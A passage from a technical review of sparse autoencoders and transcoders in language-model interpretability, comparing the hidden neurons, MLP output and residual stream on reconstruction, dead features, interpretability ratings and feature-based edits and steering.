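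Researchers use these features to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have replicated and extended this kind of analysis, so it doesn't depend on one laboratory's tools.

The replacement is far from exact, though. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that its best cross-layer transcoder had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, consistent with Anthropic's earlier results. If token accuracy has its usual meaning, the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs chooses a different next token about 41% of the time. Attribution graphs usually add error terms to correct for the mismatch on a given prompt, but these are as hard to interpret as an SAE's error terms.

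Dense connections also make the graphs hard to read, because a feature may receive small contributions from a huge number of earlier ones. The paper *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes early work aimed at fixing this during training by letting each feature depend on only a few earlier features. Many of the features and connections looked interpretable, but reconstruction error was higher with fewer connections.

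### Does a transcoder compute what the MLP computes?

Even a transcoder that reproduces an MLP's output perfectly on ordinary text may compute it in a different way. Let u measure how strongly a passage looks like Korean and v how strongly it looks like an HTTP request. Suppose each is either 0 or 2 and they are never both 2. The MLP has one polysemantic neuron, and the transcoder has two features:

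MLP: ReLU(u + v − 1)

transcoder: ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(v − 1)

The MLP and the transcoder both give 1 on Korean text, 1 on HTTP requests and 0 on everything else, so ordinary text would not reveal a difference between them. The transcoder's account is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism. On a passage with both Korean text and an HTTP request, the MLP gives 3 and the transcoder gives 2. On Korean text alone, raising v slightly raises the MLP's output by the same amount but doesn't change the transcoder's.

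Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) followed up the work on neuron circuits in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checking for this kind of mismatch in real models. They first compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs that the transcoders imitate. Many features were copies of neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, with larger shares in larger models, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

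The features that copied MLP neurons accounted for most of the transcoders' resemblance to the MLP's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The two responses agreed well on the neuron-copying features and poorly on the rest. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons of the original MLP matched its responses at least as well as the full transcoder did.

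The other features also depended more on the random seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. By these figures, about 94% of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the others. The pattern is weaker in larger dictionaries. In a transcoder with a million features, 22,000 had a match, and just over half of those were not neuron features, so transcoders seem to find some stable structure that individual neurons don't show.

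Researchers could also try to trace circuits through the neurons, without a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested replacing each MLP with its most active neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, this at first gave a larger reconstruction error than always guessing the average output. Anthropic researchers had previously reported that neurons selected by activation did worse than transcoders. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the predictions of Gemma and other models stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. The neurons still reconstructed the output vector less accurately than transcoders did.

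That comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on the difference in predictions, the measure on which they won. The Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons at commonly used sparsity levels on a measure of how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than errors, but another set of transcoders did not. The attribution graphs overlap a good deal. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested, and about 38% for that one.

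Neurons are much worse than transcoder features at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features, but for close to zero with neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, whose mixture-of-experts layers have many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. An explanation that depends on such a phrase would need many neurons but perhaps only one transcoder feature. An SAE trained on the hidden neurons might also find these phrases, since it can combine neurons, but its features would reintroduce the input-side problem.

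## Reconstruction, interpretability and interventions compared across sites

Besides using SAEs for circuit analysis, researchers want them to reconstruct activations accurately, produce features that people can understand, and allow edits that change a model's behaviour predictably. A few studies measure some of these qualities at several sites in one model, but they usually compare the MLP output, the residual stream and attention, and leave out the hidden neurons.

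### Different spaces and different baselines

Squared errors at the hidden neurons and the MLP output aren't comparable, because W_out shrinks some errors and enlarges others. The MLP output and the residual stream use the same coordinates, but vectors in the stream are usually much longer. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100 and one MLP's output has a variance of 5. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained has an average squared error of 1 at the MLP output and 20 in the stream, which is four times the variance of the MLP's output.

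In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope's SAEs left a similar fraction of variance unexplained at all sites, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently increased the model's loss more than the others. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because a large error in one MLP's output is still only a small error in the residual stream.

Loss recovered can reverse this ranking. The published version of the gated SAE paper mentioned earlier, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), reports results for every SAE on its best trade-off curves for Gemma 7B. The table below pairs SAEs from the two sites that have a similar L0. All have 131,072 features, and the unmodified model's loss is 2.54.

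| Layer | Site | Loss added by zeroing | L0 | Loss recovered | Loss added by SAE | Features alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | MLP output | 0.23 | 45.2 | 89.1% | 0.025 | 96.2% |
| 6 | Residual stream | 13.6 | 45.9 | 99.8% | 0.031 | 99.5% |
| 13 | MLP output | 0.05 | 36.0 | 76.4% | 0.011 | 99.9% |
| 13 | Residual stream | 27.8 | 31.8 | 99.6% | 0.106 | 99.3% |
| 20 | MLP output | 0.15 | 32.7 | 89.2% | 0.016 | 99.9% |
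| 20 | Residual stream | 17.0 | 29.3 | 98.6% | 0.235 | 98.7% |
| 27 | MLP output | 23.6 | 27.3 | 96.5% | 0.832 | 5.2% |
| 27 | Residual stream | 9.9 | 25.9 | 85.3% | 1.461 | 32.0% |

At layer 20, the residual-stream SAE recovers 98.6% of the loss and the MLP-output SAE recovers only 89.2%, but the residual-stream SAE adds about 15 times as much loss. The gap in added loss is much smaller at layer 6.

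At layer 27, the last layer, the order of the baseline losses reverses. Zeroing the final residual stream makes every logit equal, so the model assigns the same probability to each of its roughly 256,000 tokens, and the loss is ln 256,000, or about 12.45. Zeroing only the last MLP's output gives a loss of 26.1, far worse than uniform guessing. The MLP-output SAE therefore gets the higher score at this layer, mainly because its baseline loss is so high.

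Zeros are a poor baseline even within one site. One of the standard SAEs on the MLP output of layer 6 had an L0 of 0.2, so on most tokens it had no active features. Its reconstruction on those tokens was the decoder bias, yet it still recovered 42% of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the average vector would be a better baseline than zeros, and that the raw increase in loss may be more informative for comparing sites. Neither change would alter the ranking of SAEs at a single site.

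The raw increase in loss is also an imperfect comparison, because the two kinds of SAE don't cover the same amount of the model. An SAE on the stream after layer 20 has to represent everything the model has computed by then. Covering the same computation with SAEs on sublayer outputs would take 21 for the MLPs and 21 for attention. The MLP-output SAEs at layers 6, 13 and 20 add an average of 0.017 to the loss. If the other layers were similar and the increases added up, the 21 MLP SAEs would add about 0.36, more than the 0.235 from the stream SAE. Those are big assumptions, but the estimate shows why a small increase at one MLP doesn't make the MLP output the more accurate site overall.

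### What the gated SAE study compared

A standard SAE encoder decides which features are active and estimates how active they are in a single step. A gated SAE separates these tasks and applies the L1 penalty only to the first, which avoids shrinkage, where the penalty lowers the activations of features that are present.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated and standard SAEs at these sites:

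- the hidden neurons of a one-layer GELU model
- the MLP output, the residual stream after the MLP, and the attention heads' outputs before their final projection, at five layers of Pythia-2.8B
- the same three sites at four layers of Gemma 7B

Gated SAEs gave a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered almost everywhere, and at many sites they needed about half as many active features to recover the same share of the loss. The improvement appeared at the hidden neurons, the MLP output and the residual stream, so it gives little reason to prefer any one site. The study never compares hidden neurons with another site in the same model.

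A poor reconstruction can also come from the encoder, even if the dictionary is good. To test the dictionary alone, researchers can replace the encoder with a search algorithm that chooses the features and activations that best reconstruct each vector. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes this experiment on the hidden neurons of a one-layer model. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best reconstructions, even when the search was limited to far fewer features. The team saw similar results at other sites and in larger models.

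Comparing sites at equal L0 is complicated because a very sparse SAE may have learned a worse dictionary than a less sparse one at the same site, and the size of this effect could differ between sites. Applying the same search to each site's best dictionary would help, although the search might also find combinations of features that the model itself can't detect.

### More from Gemma Scope

In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the site also affects how reconstruction error changes over the course of a text. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero on the first few tokens at every site and then rose quickly. At the MLP output it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly, while in the residual stream it kept rising before gradually levelling off. A comparison on ten-token prompts could therefore favour the residual stream more than a comparison on full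 documents would. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as detecting short phrases, which doesn't need much earlier context.

Gemma Scope's results are also less favourable to transcoders than those of the studies in the previous section. At equal L0, transcoders on Gemma 2 2B increased the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found no such disadvantage in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because transcoders suit gated MLPs less well, JumpReLU helps SAEs more than it helps transcoders, other training details differed, or one of the implementations contains errors. In some models, then, using transcoders to make circuits easier to trace may reduce reconstruction accuracy.

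### What the public suites include

Public suites offer more choice at the residual stream than elsewhere. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for all three of its sites at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, but at only two dictionary sizes. Other sizes, up to about a million features, are available only for the residual stream, as are the SAEs for the 27B model and the 9B chat model. Someone who wants an MLP-output SAE for the chat model has to reuse one from the base model. Lieberum and colleagues found that reusing base-model SAEs works almost as well as training new ones, judged by the increase in loss, but they tested this only on the residual stream.

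They also list nine earlier open releases. Five contain only residual-stream SAEs, and there is one release each for MLP outputs, attention outputs and transcoders. The ninth is from Gao and colleagues, whose latest SAEs for GPT-2 small cover every layer and sublayer. Hidden neurons don't appear in the list.

The more recent suites described earlier have kept to similar sites. Public SAEs are therefore often enough to compare the MLP output with the residual stream, but comparing either with hidden neurons usually requires training new SAEs.

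### Dead features

One early reason to avoid the MLP was that many of the SAE's features never fired. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al.) describes its MLP experiments as a mixed success. Many of the features were easier to interpret than neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. In the early layers, however, a large share of the features were active.

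The paper calls this site the MLP sublayer, which probably means the hidden neurons, since the paper compares the features with neurons and refers to the "intermediate layers of the MLP".

Part of the problem was how they trained the SAEs. Their encoder and decoder shared one matrix, so each feature had to use the same direction for detection and reconstruction. This didn't hurt performance on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP data, and separate matrices kept more features alive. They also trained each SAE on only 5 to 50 million vectors, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used.

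The scoring rule could also exclude features just because they were rare. A feature received a score only if its activation varied within at least 20 of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long. A feature that fired once per million tokens would fail this test even if it worked perfectly.

Later SAEs on the MLP output mostly avoid the problem. In the Gemma table above, at least 96% of their features were alive at layers 6, 13 and 20. Rajamanoharan and colleagues periodically reset features that had almost stopped firing, much as Bricken and colleagues did. In Pythia-2.8B, more features died in the residual stream than in the MLP output. At layer 16, with 131,072 features in each SAE, 99% were alive in an MLP-output SAE with an L0 of 38, compared with 38% in a residual-stream SAE with an L0 of 46. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced the dictionary size for most of their residual-stream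 SAEs on Pythia because so many features had died in early runs.

Resetting features doesn't always keep them alive. In the last layer of Gemma 7B, only about 5% of the MLP-output SAE's features (roughly 6,800 of 131,072) were alive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call feature death unpredictable and found few patterns in which runs it affected.

There is less evidence about dead features for hidden neurons. Bricken and colleagues had few dead features in their one-layer model, so a large dictionary at this site doesn't have to be mostly dead. Nanda's replication is less informative, because he excluded rare features along with dead ones. Neither study shows whether dead features would be a problem in the middle layers of a large model, where Cunningham and colleagues had trouble.

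### Can people interpret the features equally well?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also asked people to rate features from several sites. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. Each rater looked for an explanation of when a feature fired, especially for its strongest activations, and then marked the feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable. The raters didn't know which site a feature came from, except that they rated the features from Gemma's attention SAEs separately.

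The raters' scores did not differ significantly between the MLP output, the residual stream and attention (p = 0.92). This is some evidence against a large difference, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected with only 114 features per site, split across two models, two kinds of SAE and several layers. Since the raters concentrated on the strongest activations, they might also have missed differences in how cleanly features fire at lower levels.

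Whether an SAE was gated or standard seemed to matter more at the MLP output than at the other two sites. Gated features there scored 0.40 higher than standard ones on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.63), while the other sites showed no clear difference. The variation between sites was only just significant (p = 0.047), so the finding would need to be replicated. If it holds up, a ranking of sites based on standard SAEs may not apply to gated ones.

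*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) used a more specific test of whether SAE features distinguish the meanings of a word. The test had 1,112 pairs of sentences, each pair sharing a word that GPT-2 small treats as one token. In half the pairs, the word had the same meaning in both sentences, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, it had different meanings, for example when one sentence was about outer space.

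For each pair of sentences containing the same word, the test was whether the same SAE feature was most active on that word in both sentences. Specificity is the share of pairs with different word meanings in which the top features differed. SAEs on attention had higher specificity than SAEs on the residual stream or the MLP. This makes sense, since attention brings in the context that tells the two meanings apart.

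High specificity alone doesn't make an SAE good at representing meanings, though. An SAE whose top feature differed in every pair would have 100% specificity, but it would also separate the pairs in which the word had the same meaning. Attention outputs could vary more from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning, which could raise specificity.

Looking only at the top feature may also put the residual stream at a disadvantage. The stream includes the embedding of the word "space", which is identical in both sentences, so the strongest feature may detect only the word. The output of one attention or MLP layer doesn't include the embedding directly. A weaker residual-stream feature could still distinguish outer space from a gap between teeth, but the test would miss it. A fairer comparison would check whether any combination of active features separates the meanings.

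The study also gives a reason not to choose a site by reconstruction error alone. Deeper layers had higher specificity even though SAEs generally reconstructed them less accurately. On a combined score that also counted whether words with the same meaning shared a feature, standard ReLU SAEs did better than JumpReLU SAEs, and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, came last. Researchers had designed JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to reconstruct better at a given sparsity. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on text from the same dataset as the test, so SAEs trained on ordinary text might rank differently.

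### What an edit does at each site

Suppose a feature has activation f and decoder direction d, and a researcher removes it by subtracting f d from the vector at the hook site. In a plain MLP, the residual stream after the block becomes:

- hidden neurons: r_mid + W_out(h − f d) + b_out = r_out − f W_out d
- MLP output: r_mid + (m − f d) = r_out − f d
- residual stream: r_out − f d

The last two expressions have the same form, but f and d come from different SAEs. At the MLP output, f measures how much of the feature this MLP wrote, while in the residual stream it measures how much is present after all the layers so far.

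Take a stream with two coordinates, one for French text and one for legal text. The stream contains (3, 0) before the MLP, which adds (2, 1), so the result is (5, 1). Suppose a feature on the hidden neurons has an activation of 4, and W_out maps its direction to (½, ¼). The SAEs at the other two sites each have a feature that points exactly along the French coordinate:

| Site | Activation | Change to the stream | Stream after the edit |
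|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 4 | (−2, −1) | (3, 0) |
| MLP output | 2 | (−2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Residual stream | 5 | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |

Only the edit to the stream removes all of the French component. If the model still behaves as though the text is French after an edit to the MLP output, the feature may be important, but earlier layers may have written it too. The edit to the hidden neurons undoes everything this pattern of neurons wrote, including the legal part, so it is more useful for testing what the pattern does than for changing one concept. Later layers can write the French feature again after any of these edits.

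In Gemma 2, an edit before the norm at the end of the MLP has a less direct effect. Suppose W_out h is (3, 4). Ignoring the learned gains, RMSNorm turns it into about (0.85, 1.13). Removing the second coordinate before the norm leaves (3, 0), which becomes about (1.41, 0), so the edit also increases the first coordinate by two-thirds. An SAE trained after the norm, as in Gemma Scope, avoids this side effect.

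At every site, subtracting f d from the original vector removes the feature without introducing the SAE's reconstruction error. Replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature also adds that error. At layer 20 of Gemma 7B, the error alone would increase the loss by 0.235 in the residual stream and 0.016 at the MLP output. Part of any effect would then come from the error and not from the missing feature, especially in the stream.

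Removing a feature also differs from removing its whole direction. Suppose a vector has a component of 4 along a feature's direction, and the encoder subtracts a bias of 1, so the feature's activation is 3. Cunningham and colleagues lower the vector only until the feature switches off, which leaves a component of 1, while removing the whole direction would leave 0. At the hidden neurons, either method can produce negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

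### Patching and steering

Instead of removing features, Cunningham and colleagues also copied them from one sentence to another. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should predict "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the feature activations, and used them to edit the residual stream of the original sentence:

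x′ = x + Σⱼ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

where fⱼ is a feature's activation on the original sentence, f′ⱼ is its activation on the second one, and the sum includes only the features chosen for the edit. They measured how closely the edited model's predictions matched those for the second sentence. At layer 11, SAE features achieved a given match with fewer changes, and with smaller changes, than principal components did. This advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without a sparsity penalty.

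Very sparse dictionaries reconstructed the residual stream less accurately, so even copying many features left the predictions further from the target.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Google DeepMind tested SAE features for steering in GPT-2 XL, using a residual-stream SAE with 131,072 features. The team started with an existing steering vector for anger, the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm". The SAE's most active feature at the end of "Anger" accounted for 16% of the total feature activation and seemed to represent anger.

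Compared with adding the original vector, adding that one feature's direction before layer 20 gave a better trade-off between the share of completions containing angry words and the increase in the model's loss on ordinary text. The added direction had to be scaled to just over 30 times the size of the feature's contribution on "Anger" itself, so the result doesn't show what the feature does at its normal strength. Counting words from a fixed list also missed some angry completions.

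Results for a wedding vector were mixed. A steering vector built from the features that the team could interpret worked much worse than the original. Some important features came from the negative prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and the team couldn't explain why subtracting them helped so much. But removing irrelevant features from the original vector improved it. Some of these features fired only on the spaces that the team had added to make the two prompts the same length.

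All of these patching and steering results, like the steering results in *DLM-Scope*, come from residual-stream SAEs, so they can't show which site is best for interventions. The hidden-neuron interventions described earlier aren't comparable with them because Bricken et al. edited SAE features in a one-layer model, while Arora et al. and Shafran et al. changed single neurons or groups of neurons without an SAE. Marks et al. removed features from several sites at once, so their result doesn't show the effect of each site separately.

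A fair steering test should be relatively easy to run, because adding a fixed vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just after the MLP, if no norm comes between them. Researchers could take features for the same concept from an SAE at each site, pass the hidden-neuron direction through W_out, and scale all three directions to the same length. They could then add each direction to the residual stream at the same point and measure the change in behaviour and the increase in loss. Since the edits would otherwise be identical, any difference would come from the directions the SAEs had learned.

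The evidence on monitoring, which uses a feature to detect when a model represents something, has a similar gap. The classification tasks of Gao and colleagues show that some residual-stream features detect known concepts well, but the tests of GPT-2 small described earlier did not include SAEs on its hidden neurons or MLP outputs. Running the same labelled texts through SAEs at all three sites would show how often each misses a concept or raises a false alarm. The comparison should include several layers, since no single MLP writes everything in the stream.
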